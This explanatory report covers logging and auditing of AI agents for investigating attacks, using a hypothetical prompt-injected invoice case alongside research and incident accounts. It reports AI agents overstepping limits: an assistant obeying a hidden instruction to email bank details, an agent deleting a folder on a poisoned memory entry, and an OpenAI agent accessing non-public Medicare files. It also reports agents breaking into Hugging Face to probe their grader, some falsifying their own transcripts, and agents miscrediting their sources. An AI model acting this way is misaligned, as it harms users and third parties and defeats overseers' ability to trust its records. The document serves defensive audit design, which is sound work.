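When Yun and colleagues supplied the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. Across all 64 cases and different styles of label, the two models gave between 12 and 16 wrong or unjustified answers even with the complete table. A short program that matched text and looked up labels made no errors, partly because the researchers derived the correct answers by the same kind of matching. Still, the result suggests that a company should run this check with ordinary software rather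 than ask a language model to read the logs.

In the theft, finding the recipient's address in invoice 17 would prove little, because the clerk had asked the assistant to email suppliers and their addresses normally appear on invoices. The test is more useful for the customer bank details, which neither the clerk's request nor an ordinary invoice would mention. If the only earlier mention of them is in the hidden line, the company has good evidence that the instruction came from outside.

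The test would help less if the attacker had changed a supplier's account number instead. Account numbers are supposed to come from invoices, so an honest payment and a fraudulent one would both trace back to an invoice. The company would have to compare the number with one it had verified earlier, perhaps by phone.

The test looks for exact matches, so it would miss an account number if the assistant had removed its spaces, or an address if the hidden text had spelled it out in pieces. If a value appears in several earlier records, the test returns all of them without identifying the one the model used. The study covers one simulated bank and no human investigators, so it doesn't show how often real logs lack the necessary table or how much time the procedure would save.

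The "provenance" field in Anthropic's transcripts describes how Anthropic captured a message. For most messages the field is empty, which means the content came from a verified request to the model. One value marks earlier assistant messages that the user's software supplied and that Anthropic could not match to a captured response. A message with the hidden line would normally have an empty field, because Anthropic captured it correctly. To learn that the line came from invoice 17, the investigator has to trace the tool result back to the call that opened the file.

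### Following an attack through a graph

Testing single values does not reveal a chain that runs through several sessions or agents. Li and colleagues propose to store an agent's activity as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows, which they call Agent-BOM. The name refers to a bill of materials, the list of components in a product. They define the graph for a system S as

B_S = (A, V, E, α)

A is the set of agents and V is the set of points. Some points represent things that exist before a task, such as models, tools and long-term memory. Others represent what happens during it, including inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. E is the set of arrows between points, such as an arrow from an action to the memory it wrote. The function α attaches security details to points and arrows, such as how much to trust a source and whether the user confirmed an action.

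An audit rule on this graph has four parts: a suspicious starting point, a path backward along the arrows to the source, a path forward to the effects, and conditions that decide whether the path is a violation. In the invoice case, a rule might start at the email with the bank details. The path would lead backward through the assistant's decision to invoice 17, an untrusted input, and forward to the outside recipient. The conditions would check that the clerk had not asked for the file to be sent outside.

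Li and colleagues built the graph for OpenClaw, an agent that can use files, email, memory and other tools, with GPT-5 as the model. They reproduced four attack scenarios that together covered ten categories of risk from a published list. In one, an attacker sent a command, disguised as a maintenance rule, to delete the agent's working folder. The agent saved the command in long-term memory, retrieved it in a later session and deleted the folder. The graph connected the deletion to the memory entry and the entry to the original message. An investigator with only the later session's transcript might have found the command in memory without learning who put it there.

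The graph also connected the cause and the harm in the other three scenarios, which involved a malicious add-on, a falsified message between agents and a forged claim of authority. The researchers demonstrated this only on attacks they had staged themselves. They did not report how often the rules would raise false alarms in ordinary work, or how well the rules would detect an attack that nobody had described in advance. Li and colleagues also rated other kinds of record against their six questions and gave full marks only to their own, so the comparison is best read as an explanation of the design.

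The graph also depends on what data the agent's software makes available. The researchers added their own recording code to OpenClaw to capture how it assembled the full prompt. A customer cannot do this inside a service that runs on Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers. A company could use an Anthropic transcript to draw the points for inputs, tool calls and results, and could add approvals from the telemetry. It could not draw points for the model's private reasoning or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), because the transcript omits them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that missing evidence produces an incomplete graph and may weaken the conclusions drawn from it.

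### Why written reasoning cannot prove the cause

A model's written reasoning can help an investigator decide where to look, as it helped explain the 120 deleted jobs in Anthropic's test. If the assistant in the invoice case had written that "the supplier requires the customer list", the company would have searched the supplier's documents first.

An agent's stated reasoning comes from the same model that the attacker may have misled. Yun and colleagues asked their agents to write a short explanation and cite their sources before each action. In preliminary tests with known attack texts, four attacks led to a harmful action that the researchers could trace to an earlier input, all on the same bill-paying task with the same model. In each case, the agent did not cite the document that carried the attack as a source for its first harmful action, although two of the agents had cited it earlier.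 An investigator who trusted the citations for that action would have ruled out the document that caused it.

Four cases cannot show how common this is. In the main study, 18 of the 64 cases had no list of sources for the action, which is some further reason for caution. The agent's explanations also did not help the two investigator models find where a value had appeared. Luna found the complete set of records in 60 cases with the tool log alone and in 55 when it also had the explanation. Sonnet found the complete set in 64 cases with the log alone and in 63 with both.

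Even an honest and complete explanation does not demonstrate the cause it describes. A more direct test is to run the task again with and without the suspicious text and compare how often the harmful action occurs. Yun and colleagues tried this in one eligible case, running the task twice with the document unchanged and twice without the text. The harmful action did not recur in any of the four runs, so the comparison could not show whether the text had caused it.

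The clerk's company could repeat the task many more times. If the assistant sent the bank details in 30 of 100 runs with the hidden line and in none of 100 without it, the company would know that the line can cause the theft. Together with a transcript in which the email comes after the line, that result would be strong evidence that the line caused the theft in the original session. The comparison is useful only if the company can recreate the original conditions, which is one reason to record the model and settings version. By then, the vendor may have withdrawn that model or improved its safeguards.

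For most purposes, the company can report what the assistant read and did without proving what happened inside the model. For example, it can report that the clerk's request did not mention the bank details, that invoice 17 did, and that the assistant sent them six minutes after reading the invoice. Someone who distrusts the assistant's explanation can check all three statements against stored text.

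### Common formats

A company that uses agents from several vendors has to combine their records before it can follow an attack from one product to another. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are meant to make this easier by standardizing the names of fields, such as the one that records which tool an agent called. Vendors have adopted them unevenly. The agent company Manus uses the standard name for that field, "gen_ai.tool.name", and adds its own names for connectors. Anthropic sends Cowork's events through OpenTelemetry but calls the same field "tool_name".

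Manus gives all events from one turn a shared "request.id", much like the code that links Cowork's events to a prompt. To search both products together, a security team would have to configure its SIEM to treat the two codes as equivalent. Formats can differ even within one product, as when Manus labels a tool call "TOOL_CALL" in one part of its output and "EVENT_NAME_TOOL_CALL" in another.

Some vendors use general-purpose security log formats. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, returns audit logs from its LangSmith platform in the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, a shared format that many SIEM systems can read. The logs use the framework's category for API calls, which suits a record of who called what and when. A security team would still need another record to learn which document supplied an argument in a call.

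The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a draft on audit trails for agents. IETF drafts can change or be abandoned, so a vendor that follows one has no assurance that others will. A customer choosing a product now would do better to ask for the log fields it needs than for compliance with a particular format.

Converting records into a common format can also lose details that have no place in it. Elastic's software for collecting OpenAI's logs can keep the original text of each event beside the converted fields. A company that keeps both can search across products and still check the vendor's original entry when a case depends on a field the conversion left out.

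## Keeping the record complete and hard to alter

A log with all the right fields can still mislead an investigator if an event was never recorded, or if someone later changed or deleted an entry. Suppose the clerk's company searches its log and finds no entry showing that the assistant read the file of bank details. The assistant may not have read it, the software may have failed to record the read, or someone may have deleted the entry.

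Later changes to a log entry are easier to detect than an event that was never recorded, because a backup may still hold the original entry and a fingerprint computed from it will not match the altered text. If the assistant read the bank details on Tuesday without creating an entry, Tuesday's log looks the same as if the assistant had never opened the file. The company can discover the omission only with evidence from outside the log.

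### File reads missing from Copilot's log

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, can search a company's files to answer an employee's question. According to Microsoft, the audit record of each exchange lists all the files, emails and other resources Copilot accessed, but in 2025 some of these lists were incomplete.

Zack Korman reports in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without an audit entry for the file. Korman, who then worked for Pistachio, a security training company, found the flaw by accident on July 4, 2025, while testing a product feature that relied on the log. Honest employees had therefore probably caused gaps in the log too. A user could also trigger the flaw deliberately. For example, an employee about to join a competitor could have used Copilot to read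 confidential files without leaving a record of which ones.

Korman describes the log as empty in these cases, but according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), Copilot created an audit event that lacked the file's name. A company would therefore know when an employee had used Copilot but not which file it had read. The list of what Copilot had read was also empty for some uses in meetings and videos until spring 2024, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Better Copilot Audit Records and Copilot Chat Appears in Classic Outlook* (2024).

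Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately, and Microsoft told him on August 2 that a full fix would arrive on August 17. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros ran a test and found the files listed in the audit record. Korman had also asked for a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known software flaws. By his account, Microsoft replied that it assigns CVEs when customers need to act, and that this fix would reach them automatically.

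That reply did not match Microsoft's published policy. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) had promised CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to install. When Korman pointed this out, Microsoft told him that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical", which Korman concedes puts it outside the policy. He says Microsoft told him on an August 14 call that it did not plan to inform customers.

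Korman also cites the CVE program's rules, which recommend a CVE if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the supplier needs to act or assess the risk. His argument is particularly strong for a flaw in a log, because a fix corrects only future entries. A hospital that had used the log in July to check who had seen a patient's file would need to know that the check might have missed something, and Microsoft could not assess that risk for the hospital. Microsoft acknowledges in its policy that some customers don't want to spend time on flaws that require no action from them, but its solution is to let them filter such entries out of its security guide.

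Microsoft's replies are known mainly through Korman. The Register called Microsoft "mum" in an August 21 headline, listed in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*. heise online's *AI assistant* adds that Michael Bargury, founder of an AI start-up, had pointed out the logging errors at a security conference in August 2024. Some customers' logs may therefore have been incomplete for a year or more.

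In its March warning about Cowork, Anthropic at least told customers which records omitted the agent's activity. Copilot's customers were promised a complete list in the documentation, so they had no reason to look for other evidence.

### Missing administrative events in Copilot Studio

A log also needs to show who changed an agent's settings. Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative events it records in Copilot Studio, its tool for companies that build their own agents, and tells customers that collection is on by default for everyone.

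In August 2025, researchers at Datadog created a test agent, changed its settings and waited 24 hours for the entries. As they report in Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), four kinds of documented event never appeared:

- changes to the agent's sign-in requirements
- changes to its conversation logging
- sharing it with other users
- publishing a new version

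Someone with editing rights could have removed the sign-in requirement, switched off the conversation log and published the changed agent, all without an audit entry. Microsoft's audit log records only conversations with signed-in users. The company might therefore have had no record of the changes or of what strangers then obtained from the agent.

Microsoft also rated this problem "important" and restored all four events by early October. In November the researchers found that two of them, which record changes to sign-in and to conversation logging, were missing again. Microsoft told them in December that it was developing another fix. By mid-January one of the two events appeared some of the time. On March 2, 2026, Microsoft reported that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. When Datadog Security Labs published these findings eight days later, the two events still did not appear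 consistently. Its article had not been updated as of September.

An entry can also exist under the wrong name. *Copilot Studio Auditing*, a post on Microsoft's forum (sachinajjaplar, 2026), describes a test in which a user changed an agent's sign-in settings and found the change logged as a change to the agent's icon. An alert for sign-in changes would have missed it. One forum post is weak evidence, but mislabelling might explain some of the events that seemed to be missing. Microsoft's documentation and Datadog's article also use slightly different names for the conversation-logging event, so an alert that requires an exact match could miss it.

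### Who should write the entry

Neither Korman nor the Datadog researchers could tell from outside why the entries were missing, but a detail Korman mentions suggests how to design a more reliable log. When Copilot reads a file for an employee, the audit log contains only Copilot's record of the exchange, not the file-access event that would appear if the employee had opened the file. Korman considers this correct, since the employee did not open the file directly. But when Copilot's record lacked the file's name, no other entry in the log provided it.

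The component that performs an access should probably write the log entry for it. A file service has to identify the file it is sending, so it can record the name before it releases the contents. The model might omit a source by mistake or because planted text misled it, and the software that assembles the answer might omit one because of a fault. If the log depends on either of them, the company can lose the entry even when the file service works correctly.

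Rahman and Kim (2026) apply the same principle to an agent's safety checks in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. An agent may keep notes about its earlier steps and skip a check if the notes indicate that it is already done, so an attacker who can write to those notes can fake a completed check. Rahman and Kim let the agent skip a check only if a separate ledger contains a matching entry, and only the trusted code that performs an action can add an entry to that ledger. The method assumes that the attacker cannot change the agent's code, and it covers only the checks that the developer has connected to the ledger.

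A file service's log entry is not enough for an investigation because the service has no information about why the assistant requested the file. The agent's software still has to record the clerk's request and the tool calls, and could pass its session code to the file service with each call. The file service could then log the session code, the clerk's account and that an assistant made the request. With those entries, the company could trace a read to the session that led to it and would not mistake it for the clerk opening the file in person.

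### A copy on the computer and a copy on a server

Cowork first stored its history on the user's computer. A history kept there can include local activity that never reaches the vendor. The software can keep recording when the network is down, and the user's company doesn't have to give the vendor another copy of its data.

But the assistant works on that computer too. If it can change the folder that holds the history, a planted instruction could cause it to delete the evidence of the theft. A vendor can keep the history outside the assistant's reach, but the user, or malicious software running under the user's account, may still be able to delete it. If someone wipes or loses the computer, the history is lost too.

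Once an entry reaches a server, nobody can change it from the clerk's computer if the account that sends entries cannot edit or delete them. The software should send entries within seconds. If it waits until the end of a session, an attacker has the whole session to alter them.

If the user's computer prepares the log entries, a fault or an attacker there can leave some out before they reach the server. Anthropic's transcripts of local sessions partly avoid this problem because they come from the requests that reach the model, so the computer can't leave out a typed instruction that the model acts on. The transcripts still omit what other programs on the computer do.

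The vendor's staff or the company's own administrators may be able to alter a server copy, and they could have a motive if their mistake caused the loss. A company that wants to rely on the record in a dispute therefore needs a way to show that nobody has changed it.

### Hash chains

The basic tool is a hash function, which computes a fixed-length value, called a hash, that identifies copies of a file. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with the same hash.

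In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the hash before it as well as the entry's own text:

h_i = H(e_i ‖ h_(i−1))

Here e_i is the text of entry i, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of an earlier hash. The table uses three entries from the invoice case, with short invented codes in place of the much longer real hashes. Someone later changes the second entry from "read customer bank details" to "read supplier list".

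| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:36, read invoice 17 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:40, read customer bank details | a94b | 03f2 |
| 3 | 10:42, emailed file to outside address | 5d80 | e617 |

A checker recomputes the hashes from the top. Entry 1 matches. Entry 2 now produces 03f2, but the log contains a94b, so something has changed. The attacker could replace a94b with 03f2, but entry 3 would then produce e617 instead of 5d80.

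If the attacker can also rewrite entry 3's hash, all three entries will be consistent with one another, and the company can't detect the tampering from the chain alone. The company needs a copy of the original last hash, 5d80, somewhere the attacker can't reach. It can also use that copy to detect whether the attacker deleted entry 3, because the first two entries would still form a valid chain, but the last hash would be a94b instead of 5d80.

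*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) addresses the related problem of protecting a log on a machine that an attacker may eventually take over. It describes a method that takes little computation and prevents the attacker from reading entries made before the takeover, or from changing or destroying them undetected. The machine uses a secret key to create an authentication code for each entry, then derives the next key with a one-way function and discards the old one. An attacker who takes over the machine finds only the current key and cannot derive the earlier keys needed to forge codes for older entries.

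The method cannot make entries trustworthy once an attacker controls the machine that writes them. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a mailing-list message in which Kelsey warned that such logs work only if the machine can be trusted when it writes them.

### Hash trees

Checking a single entry in a hash chain can be slow. An investigator who trusts only the last hash has to recompute the whole chain to confirm that the first of a million entries belongs to the log, and may have to see every entry.

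A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash, the root, covers the entire log. With eight entries, the proof for entry 3 needs only the hashes for entry 4, entries 1–2 and entries 5–8. The checker combines entry 3's hash with these in turn and compares the result with a trusted copy of the root.

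Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. A proof for one entry in a log of about a million (2^20) therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The checker doesn't have to see any other entry, so the clerk's company could use such a proof to show a customer's bank the entry for the theft without revealing the rest of its employees' work.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach applied hash trees to tamper-evident logs in 2009 and showed how the keeper of a log can prove that the current version still contains everything in an earlier one. Without that proof, a dishonest keeper could build a new tree that leaves out embarrassing entries and present its root as genuine.

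### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) describes a prototype that combines these methods for AI agents. The recorder intercepts each tool call and writes an entry covering everything from the model's proposed action to its effects, including any approval and the text of the approval request. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some vendors may prohibit customers from logging it.

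Each entry contains the hash of the one before it. After every 100 entries, the recorder builds a hash tree and joins the tree's root to the result for the previous batch:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_(t−1))

M_t is the root of batch t, and R_t is the 32-byte code that the recorder publishes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. If someone later removes a whole batch, the next batch will not match the one before it. The text of the entries never goes on the blockchain. The recorder can encrypt each entry with a separate key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of 1,000 can receive only those three keys.

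The median time to record an event was about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and each event took up 512 bytes instead of 272. An agent's user would not notice the extra time. The slowest events, which completed a batch, took around 30 milliseconds. From measurements on a test network, Bindschaedler and his co-authors projected that publishing the codes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If 200 employees' agents each made 500 tool calls a day, the company would pay about $2.30 a day on the cheaper network and store about 51 megabytes a day, plus the text of any documents it chose to keep.

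The researchers then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. With the hash chain alone, the checker found nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those to the last entry. With the trees added, it found all of them. But 10,000 events divide exactly into batches of 100, so every entry in the test belonged to a completed batch. An attacker who acts before the current batch closes could still alter its last entry without being detected. Smaller batches reduce this risk but cost more to publish.

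Only the published codes exposed a forked log, in which someone keeps two versions and shows a different one to each party. Each version forms a valid chain, so a checker who sees only one can't tell that another exists.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated work. The real agent sessions used to check the speed contained only 38 events, and the study did not compare the recorder with simpler methods such as signed summaries or a trusted timestamp service. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. The clerk's company would need a public ledger only if it expected a dispute with someone who didn't trust its records and the two sides had not agreed on a neutral party to keep the hashes.

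If the company loses its stored entries, the published code also cannot restore them; it shows only that a log existed. An operator can delay publication to gain time for tampering, so someone outside the company has to watch for late codes.

None of these methods can prove that the log contains every event. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from the recorder's goals because an action that bypasses the recorder gets no entry or hash. If Microsoft had put Copilot's audit records in a hash chain in July 2025, every hash would have matched, but the file names would still have been missing. Special hardware could let an outsider confirm that an unmodified recorder controlled the agent's tools, which would make a bypass harder, but the researchers leave that to future work.

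### Looking for events that have no entry

A company can look for missing entries by numbering events at their source. If the server receives events 41, 42 and 44, event 43 got lost on the way. The company can't use this method to find actions that never received a number. It also can't find losses at the end of a session unless the software sends a closing entry with the total number of events. If that entry is missing, the session crashed or somebody cut off the log.

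A company can check the agent's log against the independent logs of connected services. If the email service lists 212 messages sent through the assistant's connection in a week and the agent's log lists 211, the company can search for the missing one by time and recipient. The comparison works only if the service distinguishes the assistant's actions from the clerk's. It would also have helped little with Copilot's file reads, because those did not appear in the log as ordinary file-access events.

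Network and endpoint records can show that an agent was active while its log is empty. They are less precise than the agent's own log, but they may narrow an investigation. For the period when Copilot Studio's entries were missing, Datadog Security Labs suggests searching sign-in records and general activity logs to find who had used the product. Such a search could identify people to question, but not the settings they changed.

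An investigator also needs to know when each log began recording a given type of event. According to Microsoft (2025), its audit log started to include administrators' management of Copilot agents in its admin center only between late October and mid-November 2025. A missing entry from September therefore doesn't show that administrators took no such action that month.

The most direct check is to perform a test action and confirm that the log records it. A company could put a harmless file in a shared folder, have the assistant read it every morning, and raise an alarm if no matching log entry appears by the next day. The forum reply to the user with the mislabelled entry recommends testing each administrative action separately and writing down the exact event name it produces.

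*Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) describes a test for Microsoft's compliance portal. An administrator sends Copilot a harmless, made-up prompt and checks whether it left a record. If the text of the prompt is missing, the administrator checks whether auditing is on, whether a policy keeps the text and whether Microsoft documents the gap as normal. The administrator also checks whether the investigator has permission to read the text, because an entry that seems to be missing may only be hidden from that person.

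The tests have to continue after they first pass. All four Copilot Studio events passed in October 2025, but two of them failed a month later. A company that tested only when it introduced the product would have relied on those entries for months.

A few tests can miss an occasional fault. If the log loses 10% of events at random, 20 tests have about an 88% chance of detecting the problem (1 − 0.9^20). If it loses 1%, the chance is only about 18%. Faults may also depend on particular conditions, so repeating one test many times can miss them. The company should vary the requests, file types, devices and connected services, and include at least one action of each kind it would need to investigate.

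An organization should keep a record outside the product of every test's time, account, request and result. Korman could not provide a screenshot of the flaw occurring by chance because Copilot had shortened his chat history. Microsoft twice asked the Datadog researchers for more test data before reporting that it couldn't reproduce the problem.

### When logging fails

Sooner or later the agent will fail to write to its log, perhaps because a disk is full or a log collector is offline. The developer has to decide in advance whether the agent then stops or keeps working without a record.

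If the agent stops when logging fails, the clerk has to finish the invoices by hand and scheduled tasks don't run. A task that stops halfway can also leave the spreadsheet with only some of the invoices. An attacker who can disrupt the log can then disrupt the company's work. If the agent continues, employees may notice nothing, but any theft during the outage will be hard to investigate. An attacker who knows this can disable the log before stealing the file.

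The two research systems handle failure differently. If the ledger fails its integrity check, Rahman and Kim's agent has to repeat the safety step rather than rely on an earlier entry. Usually the only consequence is some repeated work. The Agent Flight Recorder lets the agent continue when the blockchain is unavailable. It keeps recording locally, but the entries lack outside protection until the connection returns, so an attacker has longer to alter them.

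A company could combine the two by storing entries on the computer for a short time, such as 15 minutes, while the collector is offline. If the collector is still offline after that, the agent could still read and summarize, but could not send messages, change records or delete files. The log would show when the outage began and ended. This seems a reasonable compromise for the clerk's assistant, which can do the most harm by sending a file or changing an account number.

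An assistant that can read but not send while logging is down might read an invoice with planted instructions during the outage, then email the bank details after logging resumes. The log would contain the email but not the text that caused it. A session that has read untrusted content without a record should therefore end before the assistant can send again, and the user should start a new one.

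If the software logs an email only after sending it and the write fails, it is too late to stop the agent. The software could instead record what it is about to do, wait for confirmation that the entry is saved, send the email and then record the result. If the second entry is missing, an investigator knows the agent was about to send the email and can check the mail system to see whether it went out. Waiting for a distant server to confirm an entry takes longer than writing to the computer's own disk, so a company might require it only for actions that are hard to reverse.

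A customer usually cannot choose how a vendor's agent behaves when logging is interrupted, but can ask the vendor and test the answer. If the agent sends telemetry, the customer could block the collector's address for one pilot account and ask the agent to read a harmless file. If the agent reads the file and no entry arrives even after the connection is restored, the agent can keep working during an outage without leaving a telemetry record.

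## Reviewing, keeping and protecting the record

With a complete log, the clerk's company would have had evidence of the theft at 10:42 on the day it happened. But if nobody read the log, the company would still have learned of the theft only weeks later, when the fraudster used the bank details. Anthropic warns customers that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control". It advises them to send agent records where their other security logs go and to name who will read them.

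Anthropic suggests that a company with no review process and no plan to create one leave the Compliance API off and write down what would lead it to turn the API on. This seems poor advice for a company whose agents handle bank details, because an outside investigator can use a log that nobody has read but cannot recover activity that was never recorded.

### Alerts, samples and investigations

An alert works best if it is triggered by a sequence of events, because each event in the invoice case was ordinary by itself. A rule could flag any session in which the assistant reads untrusted content, then accesses sensitive data, then sends an external message. The order matters because the invoice can't have caused any emails the assistant sent before opening it.

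The company would have to specify in the rule which folders are sensitive and which sources are untrusted. It would also need file paths and recipients, which Cowork's metadata-only telemetry omits. A rule that resets with each session would miss an instruction that the assistant saved to memory on Monday and followed on Thursday.

The main difficulty is false alarms. The clerk's job is to read suppliers' invoices, check them against company files and email suppliers, so legitimate work produces the same sequence as an attack. Suppose a company's employees run 1,000 agent sessions a day, or 250,000 in a working year, and three of those 250,000 contain a successful attack. If 5% of all sessions match the rule, the security team gets 12,500 alerts a year, about 4,000 for each attack, and nobody will read them carefully for long. If the rule also requires that the company has never written to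 the recipient before, perhaps 0.2% of sessions match. One person can check the resulting two alerts per working day, but the rule will miss an attacker who first sends the company a harmless message and gets a reply.

Even an accurate alert at 10:42 comes after the email has gone. An alert at 10:40, when the assistant opened the bank details, would leave two minutes, too little for most people to notice it and act. A company that wants to stop the email needs software that suspends the agent's ability to send until someone has looked. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, recommend such "circuit breakers". According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they also want an automatic response that revokes the agent's credentials, blocks its outgoing connections, disables its tools and increases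 logging, all at once. A false alarm then interrupts an employee's work, which is another reason to keep the rule narrow.

Periodic sampling, in which a reviewer reads a few sessions chosen at random, finds different problems. If one session in 1,000 contains an attack, a sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of including one. If the assistant attaches the wrong file in one session out of 20, that chance rises to 92%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find common errors, missing fields and approvals that employees give without reading, but it is likely to miss rare attacks. A company can improve the odds by drawing more of its sample from sessions that involved sensitive folders or ran with automatic approval.

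The last kind of review starts with something outside the company, such as a complaint from a customer whose account has been emptied or a news report about a flaw in the product. Someone then has to find the records of the relevant sessions and preserve them before they expire. The company should decide beforehand who may start such a search, because it lets someone read employees' work.

### A month of ordinary activity

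Some alerts need a baseline of normal activity. A rule that reports an "unusual" number of file reads, for example, needs a record of how many files the agent reads on an ordinary day. In September 2026, Rittenhouse and Johnson advised companies to start with the highest-risk agents and collect at least 30 days of baseline data before tuning detection rules. They warn that software built to recognize unusual human behaviour does not transfer to agents, because an agent may do in seconds what would look alarming from a person. AWS sells monitoring services, so it has an interest in the advice, but the reasoning is sound.

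Help Net Security points out that the riskiest agents are running while the data needed to tune detection rules is still being collected. If a vendor switches an agent on for everyone, the whole organization has a month of weak detection, rather than just a pilot group of 20 volunteers. That month starts only when somebody sets up data collection. An Owner who discovers Cowork 90 days after its release and configures a telemetry collector the same day will not have tuned rules until about day 120.

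The baseline may also be poor. Employees use a new tool differently in their fourth week than in their first, and an attack during the month can become part of what the software treats as normal. A change such as Anthropic's decision in September to switch on the browsers for Enterprise customers alters the pattern again, and the company would then probably need to collect new data for at least the affected tools.

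Some rules don't need a baseline, so a company can set them on the first day. For example, it can forbid agents to send files from the bank details folder to an outside address. Rittenhouse and Johnson consider this the most important kind of control for agents: it refuses every tool call that a policy does not allow. When a feature arrives switched on, a company can have at most a few fixed prohibitions in place at the start, and only if it knows the feature is coming.

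### The Medicare portal

An incident at OpenAI shows how long evidence can go unread. On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent in an internal test opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI, the agent was researching spending on medicines and took unauthorized steps when it had trouble finding the figures. The company found no evidence that the agent had read anyone's medical records.

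OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, which was 54 days after the access, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which used emails tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI found the incident in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it had begun because of a separate break-in in July. Without that break-in, the evidence might have stayed unread for much longer.

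OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer repeated the apology to Australian lawmakers on October 6, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

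OpenAI's account of what happened also changed. In its first email, the company reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). In its statement at the end of September, it listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). An organization that deletes its records after a first investigation could not make such a correction.

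OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for an urgent review. If so, evidence that took 54 days to find in June would now take minutes.

No outsider had planted text to mislead the agent, and the victim was not an OpenAI customer, so the incident is not evidence of how often prompt injection succeeds. Similar delays do apply to a vendor's own customers, because a vendor that discovers an attack on their agents has to find the affected sessions and then reach someone at each customer who will read the message. A small company whose only contact on file with the vendor is a billing address could easily wait longer than Services Australia did. By the time the warning arrives, the company may need records from three months earlier.

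### What 1,300 transcripts could show

OpenAI agents left far more evidence in July, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security test. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the behaviour of about 1,200 agents from some 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

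The researchers inferred from the transcripts that the agents probably wanted to understand how the software that graded their test worked, more than to steal the answers. A list of network connections could not have shown that. The researchers also had the models' private reasoning, which Anthropic leaves out of the transcripts it gives customers, so the clerk's company could not expect an equally detailed account.

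Even in these records, most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of individual actions. The researchers estimated those times and checked their method against 20 tool calls whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved. To measure how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. A company could test its own records the same way, by taking 100 emails from its mail system and looking for the tool call that produced each one.

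About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified as an experiment. The examples the researchers found were all small and easy to spot, but they could not rule out others that were better hidden. These agents had a reason to alter their transcripts because they believed a grader would read them. An office assistant usually has no such reason, but an attacker who writes its instructions does, so the record belongs on a system the agent can't change.

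The findings also depended on which records the investigators read. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added a set of 1,196, chosen because the agents had been in contact with the message board, and Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their findings. In the invoice case, a company would make the same mistake if it pulled only the sessions with an email to the attacker's address. It should start with every session in which the assistant read the invoice, because in some of them the assistant may have done a different kind of harm.

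The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in model usage over six days. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including one that left out a large amount of data. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. A person could read the clerk's session in perhaps an hour, and a company with only a few sessions to check should have a person read them.

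Companies with thousands of sessions will want an AI model to help review them, but a transcript of an attack contains the attacker's text. A reviewing model might follow the hidden instruction in invoice 17, as the clerk's assistant did. It should therefore have no way to send messages or change records, and a person should confirm what it reports.

### An attack found on day 45

Anthropic has several retention periods, and people can easily apply the wrong one. Suppose the clerk's session was on day 0 and the company learns of the theft on day 45. The table assumes an Enterprise customer that had already turned on the Compliance API and set up a telemetry collector.

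| Record | Kept for | On day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log export | 180 days | Available, without tool calls |
| Activity Feed | Six years | Available, without prompts or responses |
| Transcript, session on the clerk's computer | Six years by default | Available |
| The same transcript, with a 30-day retention setting | 30 days | Gone |
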